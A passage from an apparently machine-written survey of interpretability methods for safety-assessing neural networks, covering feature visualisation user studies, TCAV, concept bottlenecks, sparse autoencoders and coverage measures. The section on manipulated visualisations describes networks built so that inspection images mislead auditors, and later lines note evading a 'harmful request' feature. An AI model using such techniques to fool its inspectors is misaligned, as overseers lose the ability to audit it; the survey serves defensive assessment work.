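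They estimate a neuron's effect on a class score S by multiplying its activation by the gradient. Adding this up over all positions in a channel's feature map Aᵏ gives the channel's share:

share of channel k = Σ Aᵏ · ∂S/∂Aᵏ, summed over all positions

In the earlier two-channel Grad-CAM example, the shares are 2 and −3 if the average gradients apply where the channels are active. The Grad-CAM map left out the second channel, but the separate shares show that it counted against the class.

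The interface then shows each important channel as a computed image of what the channel supposedly detects. Pointing at an image overlays the channel's feature map on the photograph, which shows where the channel responded. For a photograph of a Labrador, a user could find a channel whose image looks like a floppy ear, see that it responded at the dog's ear, and check how much it added to the score for "Labrador retriever".

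Olah and colleagues prefer pictures to words because words lose detail. Their network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), has several floppy-ear channels that seem to differ in how long or droopy the ears are. Some patterns have no good name. These are fair reasons to keep the pictures, but a safety case can't rely on a picture that each reader may interpret differently.

The method also produces too much to read. A layer can have hundreds of channels, many of which affect the answer slightly, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* states that auditing them could take hours. It therefore combines channels that respond together into a handful of groups. These are much easier to look at, but each photograph needs its own groups, so an assessor could not write a lasting requirement for any of them.

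Olah and colleagues question whether a neuron means the same thing across images and whether current methods of assigning credit for a decision can be trusted. They chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so their examples may make the method look better than it is.

### Whether people can use the pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether feature visualisations help people predict what excites a channel. Participants saw nine images that strongly excite a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that excite it least. These images were either computed or ordinary photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite the channel more, a task on which random guessing would score 50%.

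Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with computed images. With photographs, included only as a baseline, they were correct 92% of the time and nearly four seconds faster. Photographs again worked better in a second experiment with 23 people, where experts did no better than laypeople. When participants saw just one exciting image, accuracy was about 65% with a computed image and 73% with a photograph.

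Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network behaves on natural images, which is a good answer for anyone who relies on the network. They also found that accuracy was only slightly higher for channels picked for their clarity than for random ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that published examples are much easier to interpret than typical channels.

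The test was also easy because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range, so a participant could often match them by general appearance. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task that more directly tested the claim that computed images isolate causes. They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different part. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more.

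The researchers recruited 323 people online, and two of the researchers also did the task as experts.

| Pictures shown beforehand | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Computed images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

(The later paper's abstract gives 68% for computed images.) The pictures helped a little, but computed images had no clear advantage over photographs. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden scored 63%, without any pictures of what the channel responds to. The experts did only one to six percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

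The patches had a fixed size and shape, which limited how precisely they could cover the relevant part of an image. Even so, the task resembles what a safety assessor needs to do. Someone who understood a "floppy ear" channel should be able to predict that covering the ear would stop the channel from activating.

### Whether newer networks have clearer channels

Larger networks have room to give each feature its own channel, so their channels might be easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with Borowski and colleagues' original task. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, mostly channels, in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about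 one million.

Accuracy was around 80% for every network when photographs were the explanation. Size and extra data made little difference, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Computed images helped less than photographs in every network tested with both.

Accuracy fell sharply on a slightly harder task, which used photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead of the most extreme ones. On this task, people who had seen computed images did little better than chance. The units that were clearest on the easy task were not reliably the clearest on the harder one. These results fit Oikarinen and Weng's finding that the photographs that most excite a channel account for little of its effect. A person can therefore recognise what most excites a channel and still know little about its ordinary behaviour.

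Testing with people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced them with a program. It uses an existing model that rates how similar two images look to people. For a test photograph q, the program compares its average similarity to the exciting images E⁺ and to the unexciting images E⁻:

d(q) = similarity(q, E⁺) − similarity(q, E⁻)

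It then estimates the probability of choosing correctly between the exciting photograph q⁺ and the unexciting one q⁻:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α · [d(q⁺) − d(q⁻)]))

The constant α adjusts the scores to roughly match the range of human scores. Suppose q⁺ has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, so d is 0.3, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, so d is −0.1. With α = 5 (an invented value), p is 0.88. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

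The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with people's scores for single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that random variation in the human answers allows. In a stricter test, the researchers used the program to pick the clearest and least clear units in two networks, and 236 new participants found the first group easy and the second hard, as predicted.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Average scores for each network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that classified photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores (correlation about −0.5). Some networks had a distinct group of units that scored near chance, and these units account for much of the difference between networks.

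The same pattern appeared as a single network, a ResNet-50, learned. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined while its accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that training first produces simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complicated ones.

These findings are a reason not to wait for better networks to solve the problem by themselves. But they don't prove that greater accuracy has to reduce clarity. The 835 models differ in many ways besides accuracy, and Cammarata found that later architectural improvements made the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer clearer.

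The program's success also casts doubt on what the task measures. The program only compares pictures and uses no description of what a channel detects, yet it predicts people's results almost as well as anything could. People may also just be choosing the photograph that looks most like the examples. Even the untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its channels responded to colour. A channel can score highly even if nobody can correctly describe what it detects.

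### Pictures that have nothing to do with normal behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which computed images are plainly wrong. They added a unit A that behaves like a feather detector F on photographs but like a doughnut detector D while someone is computing an image. It depends on a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a computed image. With a large constant k, the wiring amounts to:

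B = ReLU(D − k · E)

C = ReLU(F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph of a feather, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. A computed image starts from noise, for which E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Searching for an image that maximises A therefore produces a doughnut, even though A ignores doughnuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to make the computed image misleading for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

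Someone inspecting the network's layout could notice the extra parts. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) showed that one can produce false pictures without changing the layout and with little loss of accuracy. They suggest comparing computed images with the photographs that excite the unit most. This check is worthwhile, but Geirhos and colleagues warn that others have manipulated the top photographs too.

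Few developers would sabotage their own networks, so the results for an ordinary InceptionV1 matter more. Geirhos and colleagues computed an image for each class, fed it back through the network, and compared the activations in every layer with those from real photographs of that class. They scored the similarity on a scale where 1 means the computed image is as similar to a photograph of the class as two such photographs are to each other. A score of 0 means it is no more similar than a photograph of a different class. The scores were near 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

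Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images don't explain how the network processes natural ones. That may be too strong if it means the images are uninformative, because Borowski and colleagues' participants did learn something from them. Geirhos and colleagues also tested class scores, whereas Borowski and colleagues tested inner channels. But the Geirhos result is good evidence that an image can excite a unit by an unusual route, and an engineer who traced that route would be studying one that photographs rarely trigger.

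A better penalty can't fully solve this, because you can learn little about a function from its maximum alone. For example, suppose two units each take a single input x between 0 and 1, and one computes x while the other computes x¹⁰. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so their computed images are identical. But at x = 0.8, the first outputs 0.8 and the second about 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs excite a unit most and least isn't enough to guarantee a correct guess about whether its response to a new input will fall in the upper or lower half of its range. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the pictures usually mislead, but it does mean that nobody can rely on them without further checks.

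*VITAL* (2025) addresses the complaint that computed images take an unusual route through the network. It adjusts an image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference photographs, rather than maximising an activation. But the choice of reference photographs affects the picture, much as the penalty did. If every reference photograph of a dog includes a lawn, grass could return to the picture even though the channel ignores it.

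### A picture needs a caption

A feature visualisation doesn't describe a channel until someone adds a caption, such as "responds to fur", that can be tested and found false. In the spoon example, further pictures led to a better caption, which photographs then supported. Testing it properly would also mean looking for fur that leaves the channel inactive and for photographs that moderately activate the channel but contain nothing like fur. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm what it does.

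Channels are hardly easier to isolate than neurons, because testing one on a photograph requires running every layer before it. First-layer channels are an exception. They take pixels as input, so a tester can run one alone on a known image.

Composability looks better between neighbouring layers than across the whole network. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes its method of dividing credit as sound from one layer to the next, where the relationship is nearly linear. The shares of credit are only approximate over longer distances, and they apply to one photograph at a time. Nobody has shown that a list of captions for a network's channels predicts the network's answers on new photographs.

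The experiments with pictures give little evidence about whether channels are stable under retraining, because they scored each network's channels without testing whether the same channels appeared in a retrained network. The pictures are less stable than the channels, since a new penalty can change a computed image even when the network stays the same.

An assessor could still use the pictures to decide what to test. If the images computed for a channel that supports "dog" are full of fur, the assessor could ask for tests on photographs of fur rugs and hairless dogs. Those tests run on the whole network, so their results would be useful even if the caption turned out to be wrong.

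## Concepts and learned features as the unit

A picture of what activates a channel has to be described in words, usually by naming a concept such as fur. Some researchers therefore start with a concept, such as stripes or bone spurs, and search the network's activations for something that tracks it. Others use an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the activations and label the patterns afterwards.

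Both approaches replace the single neuron with a weighted combination of neurons, called a direction. This avoids some of the problems with polysemantic neurons. In the driving network that stored cyclists, cows and tunnels in two neurons, A and B, neuron A fired for both cyclists and tunnels, but A − B was positive only for cyclists.

### Finding a direction for a named concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors, which measure whether a concept such as stripes affects a network's answer. An analyst finds the vector in three steps:

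1. Collect pictures that show the concept and some random pictures. In some of the experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
2. Run all the pictures through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector v, of length 1, points straight across the classifier's boundary towards the concept.

The analyst then calculates how a small step in that direction would change the score S for a class:

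sensitivity = ∇S · v

TCAV score = images of the class with positive sensitivity / all images of the class

Here ∇S is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1). The sensitivity is 2·0.6 − 1·0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations slightly along v, the direction for stripes, would raise the score for "zebra". If the sensitivity is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that raises every photograph's class score only slightly can still get a 1.

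Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two well-known image networks, they found some sensible results, such as that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also tested a network that diagnoses diabetic eye disease and found places where the network diverged from an expert's knowledge.

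For a domain expert, this improves on saliency maps. A radiologist can choose the question, such as whether watermarks matter, and the answer covers a whole class instead of one photograph. But the vector depends on everything the example pictures have in common. When the researchers made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. They treat this as a sign that the vector captured the concept, but it could equally mean that the vector represents suits. They also suggest using such rankings to find biases in the examples.

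### Building the concepts into the network

An ordinary network may not contain the desired concept in a form that a linear classifier can find. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore trained networks to use concepts that people had chosen. They gave one layer exactly as many neurons as there were concepts and trained each neuron to match one of them:

concepts = g(image)

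answer = f(concepts)

In one task, the network graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. In the other, it identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three different ways and compared the results with those of a standard network.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes | Typical error in knee grade |
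|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: f learns from the true concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential: f learns from g's predictions | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint: f and g learn together | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

The 9.3% figure comes from linear classifiers trained to predict the attributes from the standard network's activations. The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on the bird task but not on the knee task.

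Of the parts considered so far, f comes closest to a software unit. A tester can run it without an X-ray by typing in "bone spur present, joint space normal" and checking the grade. A radiologist can understand its inputs, and the image affects the grade only through them. If g outputs "bone spur present" because of a flaw in the image, the radiologist can correct that one value. Koh and colleagues report that such corrections improve accuracy substantially.

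The other part, g, still has to get from pixels to "bone spur", and nobody has a specification for that. The bird labels were also imprecise, because if most crows in the data had black wings, the researchers labelled every crow as having them. The network could get the attribute right by recognising a crow, even in a photograph that hid the wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) reports that the concepts "do not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in input space". This finding relies on methods that interpret a network after training, a family that includes saliency maps, so some of the same doubts apply. But we would expect this result if the "black wings" neuron were detecting crows.

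A concept neuron can also carry information unrelated to its concept. Suppose the bone-spur neuron outputs 0.81 for X-rays from one hospital and 0.79 for those from another, whose patients have milder arthritis. When trained on these outputs, f can learn to use the difference. A radiologist who changes 0.81 to 1 would then also unknowingly remove information about the hospital. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how such leaks undermine both the meaning of the concepts and the effect of corrections. Proposed remedies include training the two parts separately and restricting each concept to yes or no.

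### Concepts in an ISO 26262 safety argument

Gesina Schwalbe and Martin Schels, of the car-parts maker Continental, hoped to find a similar dividing line in existing networks. Their paper, *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (2020), starts from the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. For a complex network, they want evidence that it passes a representative set of tests, that it is robust to small changes in the input, and that its internal concepts and reasoning are sensible. For example, a network that classifies speed-limit signs should be able to detect digits.

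Their proposal has two parts. One is to check the reasoning:

1. List the concepts that matter for the task, and find a direction for each in the network.
2. Write rules that connect the concepts, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian".
3. Use an automatic prover to check whether the network obeys the rules.
4. If it doesn't, retrain it with counterexamples or a modified loss.

The other is to split the network where the concepts appear. Engineers would delete weak connections, separate the part that turns images into concepts from the part that turns concepts into an answer, and assess each part on its own. The cut runs between early and late layers, unlike a split into one module per class. The later part would resemble Koh and colleagues' f.

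Schwalbe and Schels tested only whether they could find the concepts. They trained a small network to recognise 15 kinds of German traffic sign, with 98.2% accuracy, and looked for directions that detected digits on the five kinds of speed-limit sign. A single position in the feature map covered too little of the sign to tell some digits apart, since the lower halves of 3 and 5 look the same, so they used a window of 3 by 4 positions. For the digit 3, the area marked by the best training method had an overlap of 0.47 with the digit's true area, by the same measure used for modules. Without a preliminary round of training, the overlap was only 0.09.

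This is a modest result on an easy problem, since digits look much the same across speed-limit signs. The digit 3 probably appeared only on the 30 sign, so a detector for "3" might have been detecting the whole sign rather than the digit.

The rest of the proposal depends on assumptions that the experiment did not test. Schwalbe and Schels infer from others' work that training a network to use chosen concepts won't make it less accurate. Splitting the network also assumes that the later part needs nothing except the concepts. If information about the hospital or the weather also reaches that part, a specification written in terms of the concepts is incomplete. A prover also can't check a rule containing "usually" until someone replaces the word with a number.

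### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

All these methods can find only concepts that somebody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations h of one layer of the network they are studying. Most of the work concerns language models. In simplified notation:

z = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

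loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ zᵢ

The encoder, in the first line, turns the activations h into a list z of feature activations. This list is usually much longer than h, but most of its entries are zero for any one input. The decoder, in the second line, adds up dictionary entries weighted by z to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. The loss penalises both the approximation error and active features, with λ setting the balance between them. Instead of using a penalty on active features, TopK SAEs keep the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero.

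The driving network with neurons A and B can serve as an example. Suppose an SAE has learned the earlier formulas for cyclists, cows and tunnels as its three features, z₁, z₂ and z₃. Its decoder computes Â = z₁ + z₃ and B̂ = z₂ + z₃. A photograph of a tunnel gives A = B = 1, so z is (0, 0, 1) and the decoder returns exactly (1, 1). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1. A dictionary with only two features, equal to A and B, would also reproduce the activations exactly, but both features would be active for a tunnel and the loss would be 0.2. Training therefore favours a separate feature for tunnels. (Many SAEs fix the length of every dictionary entry at 1. The tunnel feature would then cost 0.14, which is still cheaper.)

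Now suppose the data contain no tunnels, but cyclists often ride past cows. A photograph of a cyclist next to a cow also gives A = B = 1, so the third feature lowers the loss by just as much. The SAE would learn a feature for "cyclist next to cow", even though the network stores cyclists and cows separately. A low loss shows that the dictionary describes the activations briefly and accurately, but not that its entries are the network's real parts.

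### Different sizes give different features

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would reveal a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features cannot be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested this mainly on GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

In one experiment, features from a dictionary of 1,536 entries were added one at a time to a dictionary of 768. The 657 features with no close match in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", tended to make the reconstruction more accurate when added. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

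Larger dictionaries also split features. In earlier work that Leask and colleagues describe, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split in a larger SAE into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Features can also merge. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough, but a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature per object, so the sparsity penalty favours it.

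Leask and colleagues looked for merged features by training another SAE on the dictionary entries of a large one. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, electricity and space, and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the pieces picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the dictionary entries, so many features may break down less neatly than the Einstein feature.

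They conclude that no dictionary size is correct in general, and that researchers should choose one to suit the task. This doesn't by itself disqualify features as units, because there is no single correct way to divide ordinary software either. One programmer may write a single function where another writes three. But a program runs the functions its programmer wrote, whereas an SAE isn't part of the network it describes. An assessor who switches to another dictionary therefore gets a different list of labels for the same network.

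### Different random seeds give different features

Training an SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. It compared only two seeds, and later studies that matched features one by one found less agreement.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They called a feature shared if its encoder and decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared, comparing only the decoder weights.

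| Language model | Features in each dictionary | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% |

The 75% is Gerasimov and colleagues' average, and their looser test may explain part of the gap. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between larger dictionaries. Agreement was higher between SAEs of an older type, which use the penalty in the formula above instead of TopK.

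Features that appear in only one of two SAEs aren't necessarily meaningless. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An automatic test gave this description a good score, but the other SAE had no similar feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features, which rarely reappeared, fired less often and responded more to spelling and punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the language model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so different runs may describe that region equally well along different axes. An individual unstable feature from one run then could not be carried over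 to another.

A partial remedy for instability across runs is to pool the features from several runs and keep those that reappear most. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries this way that reproduced the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Their measure of importance has a drawback for safety work. It averages over ordinary text, so a feature that fires only for a rare hazard would look unimportant.

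All these experiments kept the language model fixed and retrained only the SAE. An assessor also needs to know whether labels remain valid after someone retrains the language model, which is a harder test.

### Whether features live up to their labels

As with neurons, the texts that activate a feature don't show what it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked for ten more like them, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. They did this for each feature without using a written label, so a badly worded label could not affect the result.

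In SAEs with 65,000 features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, the average feature fired on 92–94% of the new texts, compared with 85–87% in SAEs with a million features. Larger SAEs thus have more specific features, which fire less reliably. Of 1,347 features that an automatic test rated as highly interpretable, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth. When a new text failed to activate a feature, people still judged it indistinguishable from the originals 79% of the time, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the feature, so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the texts.

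The 85% average may be optimistic because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that need a long passage of text to fire. These criteria excluded 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. Misses can also matter a great deal. If a "harmful request" feature fires on 90% of harmful requests, an attacker can evade it by using a request from the other 10%.

Labels for abstract abilities are less reliable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected features that fired more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the words or short phrases most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. The remaining features all failed further tests, in which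 a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrased real reasoning so that it didn't.

Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that the penalty on active features is partly responsible. One feature can represent a word such as "wait", which appears in many passages of reasoning, but the reasoning itself varies so much that representing it would take many features. Their definition of a reasoning feature is strict, and a feature that detects "wait" may still be useful. But an assessor who saw that feature labelled "reasoning" would wrongly expect it to fire on a proof that never uses the word.

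A label can also correctly describe when a feature fires but omit what the feature does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights to work out which words each feature makes more likely. For about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models, the top words formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". The exact share depends on the thresholds they chose. Switching off these features changed the score of the top word far more than switching off comparable features without a coherent group. Many of the other features may have effects that a list of words can't describe, such as changing which earlier words the next layer uses.

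### Trouble among the most active features

Most tests of SAEs count every feature equally, although some features contribute far more activation than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and found that the ten features that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of all feature activation. They also tested whether "dominant" features, those that supply a large share of activation, were as easy to describe as the rest.

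In the test, a language model is given a feature's description and three texts, and ranks the texts by how strongly they activate the feature. Random guessing would get the full order right one time in six. The model got it right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the others. The gap is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven types of SAE, though it was about five percentage points for TopK. The wrong rankings, more than a third in both groups, may matter more in practice than the gap, because they show how much of a feature's behaviour its description leaves out.

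Dominant features also had more near-duplicates. In one SAE, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They hardly ever fired together, so they would normally get different labels. But their dictionary entries were similar, and when Zhang and Wang added either one to the model's activations in a set of test prompts, the same word became more likely. An assessor reading the labels would count these features as separate functions, even though they had the same function at least in these prompts.

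### What reconstruction loses

One part of composability is measuring what the parts leave unexplained, and SAEs do this well. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's approximation and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Leask and colleagues report the result as the share of loss recovered, where 100% means the model predicts as well as before and 0% means it predicts as badly as when the layer's activations are all set to zero.

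| Language model | Features | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 91.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 12,288 | 97.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 98,304 | 98.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 98.5% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because zeroing a layer severely damages a model. A hypothetical model might have a loss of 3 normally and 13 with the layer zeroed. Recovering 98% of the difference would leave a loss of 3.2, so the model would typically give the correct next token about 18% less probability than it normally does. The table also covers only small models, and only one layer at a time.

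The reconstruction uses each feature's exact activation, not its description. It shows that the features add up to nearly the right numbers, but an assessor who has only the descriptions can't do the addition.

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) covers 138 studies. It separates four claims that people often conflate, even though evidence for one isn't evidence for the others: that a sparse autoencoder has recovered the right structure, that a feature's description predicts its behaviour, that the model uses the feature, and that the feature helps with some task.

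Researchers can test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers the true features only on artificial data, where those features are known. In one experiment with 128 true features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could keep 20 features active, but 23.4% when it could keep 50. Nobody knows the right number of active features for a real language model. On some interpretability tests, SAEs also get similar scores whether the language model has trained or random weights.

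To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the feature's activation and watch the output. If they simply substitute the edited reconstruction, they also introduce the SAE's errors, so Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a version that keeps the part the SAE failed to reproduce:

h′ = h + W_dec · (z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited list of feature activations. Even then, a successful edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit changed the answer by activating a dormant route.

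How useful SAE features are depends on the task. In one benchmark on controlling which language a model answers in, a direction calculated straight from the activations scored 84.5, and one based on SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap, but someone who already knows what they want to control has good reason to try the direct method first.

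### Coverage of learned features

A test report could list learned features instead of neurons. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use this idea to choose training data. They define feature activation coverage as:

coverage = task features that the new data activate / task features that the reference data activate

A language model selects the features relevant to the task by reading the texts that activate them most. For detecting toxic requests, it kept a feature for questions about robbery and rejected one that fired on the word "According". A dataset covers a feature if at least one of its texts activates the feature above a threshold. For each feature that the reference data covers but the current training data doesn't, a language model writes new examples, and the researchers keep those that activate the feature strongly.

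| Task | Baseline | Best rival method | Filling gaps in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests (area under the precision-recall curve) | 39.0% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
| Judging which answer is better (accuracy) | 62.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Following instructions (wins against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length) | 1.8% | 11.3% | 20.3% |

On instructions, 2,000 examples did about as well as 300,000 from an earlier method. On toxic requests, feature coverage correlated with performance at 0.95. Covering more of the missing features helped even when the number of examples stayed at 200, so the gains didn't come only from more data. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that features from a single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning.

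This improves on neuron coverage because an engineer who sees a gap such as "no example about robbery" knows what to write next. However, the percentage has serious weaknesses as a measure of how thoroughly someone has tested a model.

A feature coverage percentage is exact only for the dictionary used to measure it. Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one feature for theft and one for cheating in exams, while a larger SAE for the same model divides theft into burglary, bank robbery and shoplifting. Two questions, one about robbing a bank and one about hiding notes in an exam, cover 100% of the smaller dictionary's features but 50% of the larger one's. Code coverage can change in a similar way, but the branches it counts are part of the program that will run.

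Another problem is that the denominator includes only features that the reference data activate, so a kind of toxic request missing from both the reference data and the dictionary can't show up as a gap. Feature coverage, like neuron coverage, also ignores whether the answer was right, so a request for help with a burglary covers the burglary feature whether the model refuses or draws up a plan.

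### Looking for behaviours nobody expected

Most researchers who found these problems don't conclude that SAEs are useless. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a vocabulary of features can support exploration even without a predefined target.

Canonical units matter least for exploration. To train a classifier for a concept, an assessor must already have the concept and some examples of it, whereas an SAE offers thousands of candidate concepts without requiring either. In a hypothetical case, an assessor examining a model that advises people on loans notices that a feature labelled "night shifts" fires more often when the model turns someone away. The assessor can run the model on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's working hours. If the answers differ, the assessor has found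 a real fault, even if no other SAE has a feature for night shifts. If they don't, the assessor has spent an afternoon on a misleading label.

If an SAE's dictionary has no feature for deceiving users, the model may still deceive them. The dictionary might be too small, the feature might not fire reliably, or an SAE trained with another seed might have found it. Training several SAEs uncovers missing features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine on the same layer of Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

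## Kinds of input as the unit

Users already have words for situations, such as "pedestrians at night", so a tester can describe how the whole network behaves in each kind of situation instead of looking for parts of it. The speed limiter's code divides inputs into kinds, with one branch for speeds above 90 km/h and another for all lower speeds. A network's code contains no such divisions, so people have to list the kinds of input themselves.

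### Splitting up the domain

Aravantinos and Diehl think engineers can break down the situations in which a network has to work, although they argue that engineers cannot break down the function they give it. One of their requirements is to recognise obstacles in an urban setting. If all the training photographs are urban, they all trace to this requirement, and the trace doesn't explain why any particular photograph was included.

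The domain coverage model fills this gap by splitting "urban" into named parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each photograph traces to a part, and each part to the requirement. Listing the parts can also expose misunderstandings about, for example, whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban.

If too many photographs trace to one part, the part is probably too coarse, and tracing to it explains little. If too few trace to it, the part is probably too fine, and the team will never collect enough data to fill every part. Aravantinos and Diehl let each project define "too many" and "too few". They also accept that engineers may have to adjust the parts after seeing the data, which is unusual for a requirement. But the rule depends only on the amount of data, and a part with 200 photographs of children may need splitting more urgently than one with 10,000 photographs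 of empty roundabouts.

An anonymous reviewer said the model looks much like an operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as road type, weather and light. Aravantinos and Diehl agree that the two are close when a network works directly on sensor data.

### A worked example with three attributes

Suppose a team describes photographs of pedestrians by light (day, dusk or night), weather (dry, rain or snow) and pedestrian visibility (full or partial). These attributes give 3 · 3 · 2 = 18 combinations, or cells.

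Testing every cell soon becomes impractical as attributes are added. Ten attributes with three values each give 59,049 cells. A cheaper goal is to cover every pair of values, such as "night" with "snow". The three attributes here have 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs, and nine photographs can cover them all:

| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Partly hidden | Full view | Full view |
| Dusk | Full view | Partly hidden | Full view |
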